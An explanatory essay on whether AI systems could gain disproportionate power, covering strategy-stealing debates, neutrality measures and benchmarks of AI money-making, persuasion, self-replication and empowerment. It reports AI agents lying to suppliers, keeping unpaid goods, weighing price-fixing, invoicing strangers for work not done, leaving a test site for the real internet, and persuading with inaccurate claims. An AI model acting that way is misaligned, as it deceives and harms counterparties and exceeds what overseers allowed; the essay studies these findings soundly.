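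B would press the button, because $0.6\times3=1.8$ is more than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A can predict this. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, and passing is worth only $0.6\times2=1.2$, so A surrenders and gets 2. If A cared as little as B does about the other player winning, it would press the button and win 60% of the time. A has the same options either way, so its chance of winning falls from 60% to zero only because of what it wants.

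Small groups can also benefit from safety measures that larger groups fund. Suppose a measure against extinction takes 2 units of resources and is worth 3% of whatever a group holds. A group with 99 units gains 2.97 and is willing to fund it, while a group with 1 unit gains 0.03 and isn't. Funding the measure leaves the large group with 97 units, so the small group's share rises from 1% to 1.02%. One such measure makes little difference, but the effect would build up over many of them. A reckless group could gain more by ignoring risks. Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a big problem, since somebody who is trying to kill everyone is much more likely to succeed than somebody who is merely careless.

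The third group of failures arises because humans want other things besides long-run influence. They want to stay alive, so an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and humans have no equivalent threat if the AI can survive without a body. However, machines also rely on complex infrastructure, which might be as vulnerable as the ecosystems that humans depend on. Humans could in principle store themselves safely while their AI systems compete on their behalf, but Christiano expects most people to hate that idea. People also want to stay in touch with the world, which exposes them to arguments and manipulation that could change their goals. Their many other preferences, such as not wanting to cheat their neighbours, rule out some profitable strategies.

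Finnveden left two of the eleven out of his groups. The first is that values change between generations. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make his descendants share them. Christiano worries less about this than about AI, partly because our own values wouldn't exist if earlier generations hadn't given way to later ones. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will be making most decisions within 60 years, which would make passing control to the next generation optional. The second is the possibility that we live in a simulation, which might change the best strategies in ways that are hard to predict.

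The assumption is probably false as a universal claim, but its usefulness depends on how large the failures are, which we can't determine from this list. If humans with 99% of the resources would end up with 97% of the influence, counting resources is still a good way to forecast influence. Counting resources would be badly misleading if those humans might end up with 10% because nobody can build an AI that does what they want.

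### Can an obedient AI keep up?

Wei Dai's main objection in the comments on Christiano's post is that humans may have to choose between staying in control of their AI systems and competing with unaligned ones. Christiano hopes to build "corrigible" systems, which help people correct them and stay in control. Such a system serves its user's short-term preferences instead of pursuing its own theory of what the user ultimately wants. But users make mistakes and can't understand every strategy. An unaligned AI can plan far ahead with superhuman skill and has no reason to limit itself to plans a human could follow.

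Wei Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may see that your opponent has the better position, but you can't do anything about it unless you let a program of your own choose all your moves. That program would play to win and ignore any other preferences you had about how to play.

Christiano answers that the short-term preferences he has in mind are broader than "start a car company". The user might instead want the AI to make money and leave the user in control of the money. The preferences that count are those the user would have after thinking it over, so the AI can gather a resource whose value the user hasn't noticed. The AI can also apply whatever procedure a rival used to find its strategy to gaining flexible influence, without having to watch the rival and imitate it.

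This answers the worry that a rival might keep its strategy secret. It is less convincing about the procedure itself, because a chess program only has to win, while an AI that gathers influence for an undecided user has to prepare for many possible goals. Christiano says that even an AI that understands nothing about its user should do no worse than one that looks for strategies useful for a variety of long-term goals. But then the AI has to decide how much weight to give each goal. Land, for example, is more useful for a goal that needs food, and chips for one that needs computation. Measuring "a similar amount of flexible influence" therefore requires a distribution over goals, as POWER does.

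A second disagreement is about patience. Christiano suggests considering only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. He says this part is smaller for people who care less about the long term, which may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage but doesn't otherwise change the argument. Wei Dai finds this too glib. If people would care much more about the long term after reflection, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what they would have wanted. He also isn't sure that the advantage would occur only once.

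Whether equal resources give rival goals equal influence depends on how people spend. Suppose a household and an AI start with equal wealth, and each earns 5% a year. If the household sets aside half of its wealth to enjoy now and reinvests the rest, its long-term fund will always be half as large as the AI's. But if it spends half of its income every year, its wealth will grow by only 2.5% a year, and it will have about 30% as much as the AI after 50 years and 9% after 100. Christiano himself worries that people will neglect the long term, and especially that they will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

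Wei Dai also imagines an unaligned AI whose most effective strategy involves creating minds that suffer. Humans might be able to copy the strategy but refuse to, and the AI might choose it because they would refuse. Christiano says it isn't clear to him whether an AI could do this deliberately, but he agrees that people who actively want a lifeless universe would have an advantage over everyone else.

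Finally, some important decisions might go worse if humans put them off while they race for resources, because what they learn in the meantime could weaken their position in later bargaining. Finnveden replies that this applies only to what they learn about bargaining, and that learning how to cool computers better, for example, should do no harm.

### Goals that favour using resources up

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that the hardest version of the problem would remain even if people could give AI systems any goals they liked. He expects human workers to become uncompetitive, but this needn't put human values at a disadvantage. Humans could rely on AI systems the way a parent who hires a security guard relies on the guard's strength to protect the children. He is more concerned that some values may be a disadvantage in themselves, whether humans or AI systems do the work.

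He distinguishes this from races that everyone would prefer to stop, such as an arms race in which both sides would be happier with smaller arsenals. Wei Dai has used a simple model of a race to colonise space. Two colonisers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If one spends $c$ of what it owns and the other spends $d$, the first wins a fraction $c/(c+d)$ of the second galaxy. If all it wants is to own as much as possible at the end, its payoff is

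$$0.5-c+\frac{c}{c+d}.$$

A coloniser's total is highest when $d/(c+d)^2=1$. The other coloniser faces the same problem and spends the same amount, so $c=d=0.25$. Each keeps 0.25 of the first galaxy and wins half of the second, for a total of 0.75. If they had agreed to spend almost nothing and split the second galaxy, each would have ended up with nearly 1. The race wastes half of the first galaxy, but it is neutral in competition because the colonisers start and finish equal. Both would like to stop the race, so they would benefit from a way to make binding agreements.

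Carlsmith's harder case is "locusts", agents that only want to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust will burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner because it has no other use for the galaxy, whereas a coloniser who wants to build something with it won't.

Suppose one coloniser in the model is a locust that cares only about capturing new territory. It spends all of its 0.5 share of the first galaxy. The other coloniser does best by spending about 0.21, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves the locust with 71%. Including what is left of the first galaxy, the ordinary coloniser finishes with about 0.59 and the locust with 0.71, although they started with equal resources.

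The ordinary coloniser could copy the locust by also spending 0.5. They would split the second galaxy equally, but the ordinary coloniser would end up with 0.5 in total instead of 0.59. So the strategy-stealing assumption can fail even when an agent can use its rival's strategy, because doing so would leave the agent with less of what it wants.

An agreement doesn't make their influence equal either. A locust that cares only about territory might accept 75% of the second galaxy in return for not racing. Both sides would gain, but the ordinary coloniser would still get only a quarter of it. If the locust values burning resources for its own sake, as Carlsmith's locusts do, it has no reason to accept.

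One reply is that defence may be much easier than attack in space. Everything is far away and hard to reach, so whoever reaches a galaxy first might hold it by using only a small part of its resources for defence. A commenter on Carlsmith's argument thought this about 80% likely, and estimated that ignoring the locusts would therefore lose around 20% of the future's value. But the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. Easy defence also protects only what an agent already holds, so it doesn't prevent a race for unclaimed galaxies.

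A better reply to the race itself is that burning more resources might not win much more territory. If a tiny fraction of a galaxy is enough to send probes in every direction at close to the speed of light, the locust gains almost nothing by burning the rest. Wei Dai responded that the locust could send more ships instead of faster ones. The model's result depends on the assumption that territory is divided in proportion to the resources each side burns. If burning 0.01 were enough for each side to get half of the new galaxy, the ordinary coloniser would also keep 0.49 of its original 0.5. Whether the contest is neutral therefore depends on the physics of space travel as well as on the colonisers' goals.

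Everyone else could also coordinate against the locusts by banning the creation of agents with such goals or limiting how fast anyone may expand. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some such restrictions, but they also frighten him, because an authority strong enough to enforce them could become a tyranny or prevent people from ever trying anything new.

He admits that choosing locusts as the opponent is slightly unfair. We should expect some possible set of values to have an advantage over ours, and real competition may never produce the worst opponents. His example still shows that a situation can be neutral between some goals but not others. An analyst who expects only rivals that want to keep and use their resources can expect them to do about equally well in this race, but that forecast would be wrong if even one rival were a locust.

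### Measuring an AI system's neutrality

Forecasting who will control distant galaxies is largely guesswork, but it is more manageable to ask whether a particular AI system serves some goals better than others. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, proposed a way to measure this in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). His proposal adapts attainable utility preservation, a type of impact measure like Turner's that penalises an AI system for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals.

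In the version Hubinger starts from, the penalty is the average size of these changes over a chosen set of goals, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that determines how heavily impact counts. Suppose a shortcut would change a robot's prospects for three goals by +0.2, −0.1 and 0. The average size of the change is 0.1, so with $\lambda=2$ the penalty is 0.2. If the time saved by the shortcut is worth 0.15, the robot will take the long way round.

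Hubinger is interested in how evenly an AI system helps different goals, rather than how much it changes overall. Let $M(u)$ be what the system does when somebody gives it goal $u$, let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing, and let $V_u$ measure how well that goal turns out. His measure is the standard deviation of the gains over a set of goals $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$N(M)=\operatorname{stdev}_{u\in\mathcal{Y}}\big[V_u(M(u))-V_u(\varnothing)\big].$$

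If the standard deviation of the gains across goals is zero, every goal gains equally. Suppose two systems serve the same three goals. The first improves each by 0.30, while the second improves them by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. The average gain is 0.30 for both, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first system and about 0.23 for the second. If three people with equal resources each used a copy of the second system to pursue a different one of these goals, the person with the first goal would soon be far ahead.

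The measure lets a system respond to each goal. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Turner described a maze with half its destinations behind a one-way door on the left and half behind one on the right. Any fixed route strongly favours some destinations, but a system that chooses the correct door once it knows the goal can reach any of them equally well.

Turner also persuaded Hubinger to drop the absolute value. If a system changes three goals by +0.3, +0.3 and −0.3, the absolute values are all 0.3, so their standard deviation is zero even though the system set one goal back. Without the absolute value, the standard deviation is about 0.28.

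Hubinger wants a neutral system to preserve whatever distribution of resources or success the goals started with, and a standard deviation of zero doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two goals start at 0.1 and 0.6, and each gains 0.3. The standard deviation of the gains is zero, but the ratio between the goals changes from 1:6 to 4:9. Gains proportional to the starting levels would keep the ratio constant, but their standard deviation would not be zero. Hubinger treats the formula as a starting point, so a later version could measure proportional gains instead.

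The gains also need comparable units. Hubinger assumes that somebody has already put every goal on a common scale, but the result can depend heavily on how they do it. The table shows what happens to the earlier gains when we double the maximum of the first goal's scale, and when we add a goal that nothing can advance.

| | Gains | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
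| Uneven system | 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Uneven system, first scale doubled | 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Even system, with an impossible goal added | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Doubling the scale halves the standard deviation without changing the system's behavior. The pi agent's goal is especially susceptible to this rescaling because it has no natural maximum.

The last row illustrates an objection from a commenter on Hubinger's post. No system can build a perpetual motion machine, so if the set of goals includes building one, even the fairest system will appear biased. The commenter thought some kind of normalisation might help but didn't know which. We could divide each gain by the largest gain any system could achieve. This would work for the village agent, since raising consent from 30% to 32% would count as complete success. But for the perpetual motion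 machine, it would require dividing zero by zero, and for most realistic goals, nobody knows the largest possible gain.

### Adjusting for difficult goals

In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), Hubinger tried to avoid the problem by measuring success in a different unit. Imagine listing every action open to a system and ranking them by how well they serve a goal. A "quantilizer" picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the list, which is roughly like trying $1/q$ random actions and keeping the best. If a system serves the goal as well as a quantilizer with fraction $q$ would, it has

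$$-\log_2 q$$

bits of optimisation power for that goal. A system that matches a random choice from the best 1 in 1,024 actions has 10 bits. It is compatible with strategy-stealing, in Hubinger's sense, if its optimisation power varies little between goals.

This lets us compare hard goals with easy ones. Suppose one copy of a system works for the pi agent and another for the village agent, and each does as well as a random choice from the best 1 in 1,024 plans for its goal. Both copies have 10 bits, even though the first computes trillions of digits and the second adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of consent. The system is neutral in that it works equally well for both agents. But the agents still differ in how able they are to get what they want, so a measure that counted each agent's access to the system as a resource still wouldn't be neutral in scoring.

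The new unit doesn't help with every goal. For the perpetual motion machine, all actions are equally useless, so ranking them is meaningless. Satiable goals cause a similar problem. If the best 1% of plans all prove the theorem, a system that reliably picks one of them does as well as any quantilizer that samples from the top 1% or less. Its optimisation power could therefore be anything above about 6.6 bits. Hubinger suggests excluding such goals by requiring that a more selective quantilizer always do better, which would exclude the theorem agent.

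The result also depends on how common each action is in the original list. Hubinger proposes giving simple plans more weight than complicated ones, so that goals which need complicated plans require more optimisation power. Commenters on his follow-up post thought the measure should also allow for how complicated the goal is. Otherwise, a system that has to store a description of its goal might look better at serving complicated goals than simple ones only because their descriptions are longer. One commenter was unsure, because a system with a fixed, built-in goal doesn't serve other goals equally well, even if its designers could easily change that goal.

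Hubinger mainly worries that AI systems will be better at goals that are easy to measure, as he thought training methods already were at the time. He imagines an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at improving the world, Pichai may give it more and more influence for profit without noticing what this does to his other goals. Even if he notices, he may feel unable to stop while Google's competitors use similar systems.

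## What has been measured in actual AI systems

Hubinger worries that AI systems will be better at goals that are easy to measure. Researchers could test this by giving one system several goals and comparing the results, but they rarely do. A typical test gives a system one goal and counts one resource, such as the money it has at the end, and working out what the score implies about other goals takes some care.

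### Compute that goes into a system and compute it can use

Regulators mostly count the compute that went into making a system, as the EU's AI Act does with its threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens took about $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data it would have taken about $3.6\times10^{25}$, which is above it.

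A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, assess the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that the model does not pose serious risks. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, for instance because a large number of businesses use it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and puts further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

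All of these numbers describe the developer. Training compute gives some indication of what a model can do, but it doesn't measure the resources the model has. If a developer runs one copy of a model on a single processor for an hour and another on 10,000 processors for a year, the two copies have the same training compute, but the second can direct vastly more compute. Training compute also isn't measured relative to any goal. It is useful to regulators because more of it has generally produced models that are better at many things, but they can't use it to determine which things.

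Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied two agents that could direct their own compute. Each had $3,000 of credit for calls to AI models, further credit for graphics processors, and six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Neither paper was good enough, and both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could check their balance and were encouraged to use it. Another $3,000 would presumably have made no difference. Unlike the theorem agent, which has no use for more compute because its goal is satiable, these agents had an unmet goal and plenty of compute left but didn't work out how to use it.

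### Money in simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. An agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Its score was its net worth, which included its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale price.

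Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

Even here, the result depends on whether one counts cash or net worth. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and the runner-up, OpenAI's o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth in the experiment. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet had built up a large stock and kept ordering more when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

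The second version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, scores the agent only on its bank balance after a simulated year, and the agent's instructions state this. It adds suppliers who cheat or go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports results for these three new models, both alone and in an "arena" where they ran competing machines at one location.

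| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | did not take part |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | did not take part |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three competitors earned less in the arena, as the relational view of power predicts. GPT-6 Sol's balance was 27% lower, while Opus 5.5's was only 12% lower. Opus 5.5 moved ahead of Grok 4.7, but the gap was less than $200 over four games and could easily be luck.

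The balances also leave out the fees for running the models. A simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead from about $1,087 to about $381. The simulated business doesn't pay the fees, so they should be subtracted only if we are measuring the agent together with whoever pays for it.

A high balance can reflect what an agent is willing to do as well as how skilled it is. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still had the highest balance, so dishonesty wasn't necessary for success. Opus 5 suggested fixing prices or went along with it in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and always decided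 against it. Refusing to collude can't explain why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, since it then had no rivals to collude with.

These scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would achieve goals other than money. In these tests the agent's assigned goal is to have as much money as possible, so the resource and the final goal are the same, and an agent with $15,000 has by definition done better than one with $9,000. But the pi agent would still have to turn the $15,000 into compute and the compute into digits, and the village agent might find nothing worth buying.

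A high score on other tests doesn't guarantee a high balance either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account that Fable 5.2 recognised it was in a test and even recalled details of the original paper. By that account, it also mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, suspected that its trading partners were fake, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its Vending-Bench 2 result may therefore understate what it could earn in a business it believed to be real.

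AI systems can also get very different results in a different simulated business. *CEO-Bench* (2026) gives an agent a fictional software company with no customers and $1 million, and counts the cash left after 500 simulated days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, and many costs come weeks before any revenue. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt, and that a simple set of fixed rules with no AI beat nearly all of them. The assigned goal is almost the same as in Vending-Bench 2, so the difference in results comes from the environment. Neither test measures a general ability to make money.

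By late 2026 there were similar benchmarks for supermarkets, single online shops and groups of shops that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the idea to vending machines at several sites, notes that most of these benchmarks score the accumulated economic outcome, and that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded. The reason for success matters when measuring power, because skill at negotiating might help an agent with many goals, whereas knowing when people buy cold drinks would help with very few.

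### Businesses with real customers

Real suppliers and customers can ignore an AI system, whereas simulated ones follow rules that somebody wrote. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, spent about $360 and used about $2,800 in model fees. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 would have easily ranked first on a measure that counted money billed, because it sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs then cancelled the invoices.

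Andon Labs ran a larger test at the end of November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. The table adds up the sales and losses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

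| Model | Sales in all five businesses | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. Making 11 sales seems like better evidence of what a system can do with money than making a small loss, but a ranking by profit puts the small loss first. The test also lasted only 77 hours. Few human businesses make a profit that quickly, so the losses don't show that the models couldn't run a profitable business over a year.

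It is harder to say what an agent holds in longer deployments. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs signed a lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. The company also operates real vending machines in offices. Andon Labs says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that the agents make all the business decisions and that its own staff may restock the machines for a fee. The agents can direct a lot of resources, but the company holds the lease and can presumably cancel the card.

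### Success at obtaining resources

Safety researchers have also tested whether AI systems can acquire resources in more direct ways than running a shop. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test parts of an AI system's ability to replicate without human help. The tasks form 20 families in four areas, one of which is obtaining resources such as money and compute. In each task the system had a narrow, assigned goal that it either achieved or didn't.

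Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when the institute counted only the hardest version of each. The score is generous because it measures the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{10}$, which passes 50% once $p$ exceeds 6.7%. A success rate that low may be enough for a system that can retry freely, but a system whose first failure alerts somebody will do much worse than its score suggests.

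The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These rates are for separate components, so success at several in a row would be less likely. With four independent steps at 60% each, the chance of completing all four is only about 13%.

Money and compute have many uses, so success at obtaining them is relevant to more goals than success at selling crisps. But the tests stop when the system has the resource. They show that it could get more compute, which would help the pi agent a lot but wouldn't help the theorem agent. AI agents also don't always need to own resources to have an effect. In several incidents during 2026, agents that owned nothing affected outside organisations' systems.

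### Influence over people

The best evidence on social influence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026), a set of experiments that analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The difference between the groups is close to Dahl's measure of power over people.

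The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
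| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters still lost to the AI after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

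Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI make more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. This is a problem for using these scores to compare agents with different goals. An agent that wants people to agree, for whatever reason, can use all of the AI's persuasive abilities, but the village agent wants free consent, so it can't count people it won over with false claims. The study doesn't report how many there were.

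In the final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Since nobody could give more than £1, the result may not carry over to larger donations.

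In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The scores therefore represent much more influence for an agent whose goal depends on a single vote tomorrow than for one that needs people to hold a view for years.

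The AI's lead also varied by topic, from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy positions. The experiments supplied the audience by paying people to sit through a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. An AI system trying to influence the public would have to find its own audience. Access to willing listeners is a resource separate from persuasive skill, and the study held it fixed.

### Power in text games

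An older benchmark, MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023), was meant to score several kinds of power at once. It uses 134 text adventure games in which an agent chooses actions to collect points and achievements. The benchmark scores power separately, using scene annotations that record how each choice affects the world. A language model produced most of these annotations.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) gives the formula. It adds up four amounts over the scenes in a game and averages the total over several games played by the same policy:

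$$\text{Power}(\pi)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(E_{\text{watts}}+E_{\text{money}}+E_{\text{well-being}}+E_{\text{influence}}\big).$$

The watts stand for physical power, money for economic power, and the last two terms for effects on other people's well-being and social status. The formula adds these terms without explicit weights, so the choice of units determines how much each one counts. Using kilowatts instead of watts, for example, would make physical power count for a thousandth as much. The formula therefore has the same index problem as Rawls's primary goods.

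The formula also counts what an agent does with its power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world, but under the formula a king who never gives an order would score about as low as a beggar. This suits the benchmark, which was meant to test whether agents that pursue points behave badly along the way. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving well, but they could steer agents towards less harmful choices while keeping some of the points.

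Later work has mostly continued in this direction. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* uses 30 of the games to test a way of steering an agent's choices as it plays, without retraining it. *SysAdmin*, the benchmark that treats attempts to get unnecessary permissions as power-seeking, tests for this behavior in realistic office work rather than in stories. Both are more informative about how an agent behaves than about how much it could do.

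### Estimating empowerment

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried to score agents without relying on an assigned goal, by measuring how much information their actions carry about what happens later. Empowerment in the original sense assumes that the agent chooses actions in the way that maximizes this information. Song and colleagues instead use the actions the agent really takes, and call the result effective empowerment. An agent that controls two switches but always leaves both on has 2 bits of empowerment in the original sense and 0 bits of effective empowerment.

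Their method trains a neural network to recognise which of several later texts really followed from a given moment in an agent's work. The network does this once with knowledge of the agent's action and once without. If knowing the action makes the later text much easier to recognise, the action had a large effect, and the improvement gives the estimate in bits. In small puzzles where it is possible to calculate the right answer, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.)

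Song and colleagues then compared empowerment with success at assigned tasks on WebArena, a set of imitation websites, using four models from 2024 and 2025. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between the two was 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, they were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks required reasoning about prices and all the agents could already navigate the site. Across all four sites together, the correlation was only 0.39. On τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, the overall correlation was 0.71.

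Models sometimes had high empowerment but performed poorly. On an imitation of Reddit, one model had fairly high empowerment and poor results because it left the site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. Its actions there affected what it saw next but didn't help with its task. In a retail version of τ-bench, where all the models failed nearly every task, the smallest models had the highest empowerment because they invented tools that didn't exist and received many different error messages in reply. The measure is meant to work for any goal, but it counted this as control even though it would help with hardly any goal.

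The theory behind the method also depends on an assumption about goals. Song and colleagues expect empowerment to track success because of an earlier result that holds when rewards are spread uniformly over possible states. That uniform distribution of goals is wrong for a shop where customers mostly want cheap printers.

The method did better at spotting moments when an agent gained access to something. In a version of one site where the agent had to find a username and password before it could log in, typing valid details averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment is never negative, so the negative score comes from the approximation.) The agent received no reward for logging in. A regulator who wants a warning whenever a system's options suddenly expand might find this useful, even if the overall score is a poor guide to ability.

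### Goals that are hard to check

None of these tests compares goals on equal terms, which is what Hubinger's neutrality measure would require. The closest evidence is about whether a computer can check the agent's success. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks took experienced developers a little over an hour on average. METR then judged Claude's code in two ways.

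The agent passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed by hand was ready for the projects to accept. Even code that passed every test had problems with its own test coverage, documentation or style, which METR estimated would take an experienced developer 20 to 30 minutes to fix. So the agent was fairly useful for getting tests to pass, but less useful for improving the project.

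The second goal is harder, since acceptable code generally has to pass the tests and meet other standards too. A drop from 38% to zero therefore doesn't prove a bias towards goals that are easy to check. One way to allow for the difference in difficulty is to compare the agent with people. The projects' own developers routinely write code that meets both standards, so the stricter standard would lower their success rate much less than it lowered the agent's. This suggests that the agent really was better at passing tests than at writing acceptable code, though the evidence covers only one model from early 2025.

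Kirgis and colleagues extend the comparison to work that no automatic test can score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help and left half their budget unspent. The reviewers gave the resulting papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. But Kirgis and colleagues also cite several cases where agents have beaten human experts on research tasks with a fixed metric to improve, such as the time needed to train a small language model.

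The agents failed despite getting reasonably good feedback, which they couldn't put to use. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human experts found later. The agents responded by adding caveats. They had tested their ideas on small, handmade data sets and given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they didn't fundamentally change course after that.

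Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had answered the same questions themselves, and they knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have appeared since. The original authors also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer, so part of the gap may come from the length of the work rather than the difficulty of checking it.

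Separating these explanations would require goals that take skilled people equally long but differ in how easily a computer can check the result. For each goal, one could divide the agent's success rate by that of skilled people with the same budget. Suppose an agent succeeds at 45% of checkable tasks and 10% of uncheckable ones, and people succeed at 50% and 40%. The ratios are 0.9 and 0.25, so someone who relied on the agent instead of hiring people would succeed 10% less often on checkable tasks and 75% less often on uncheckable ones.
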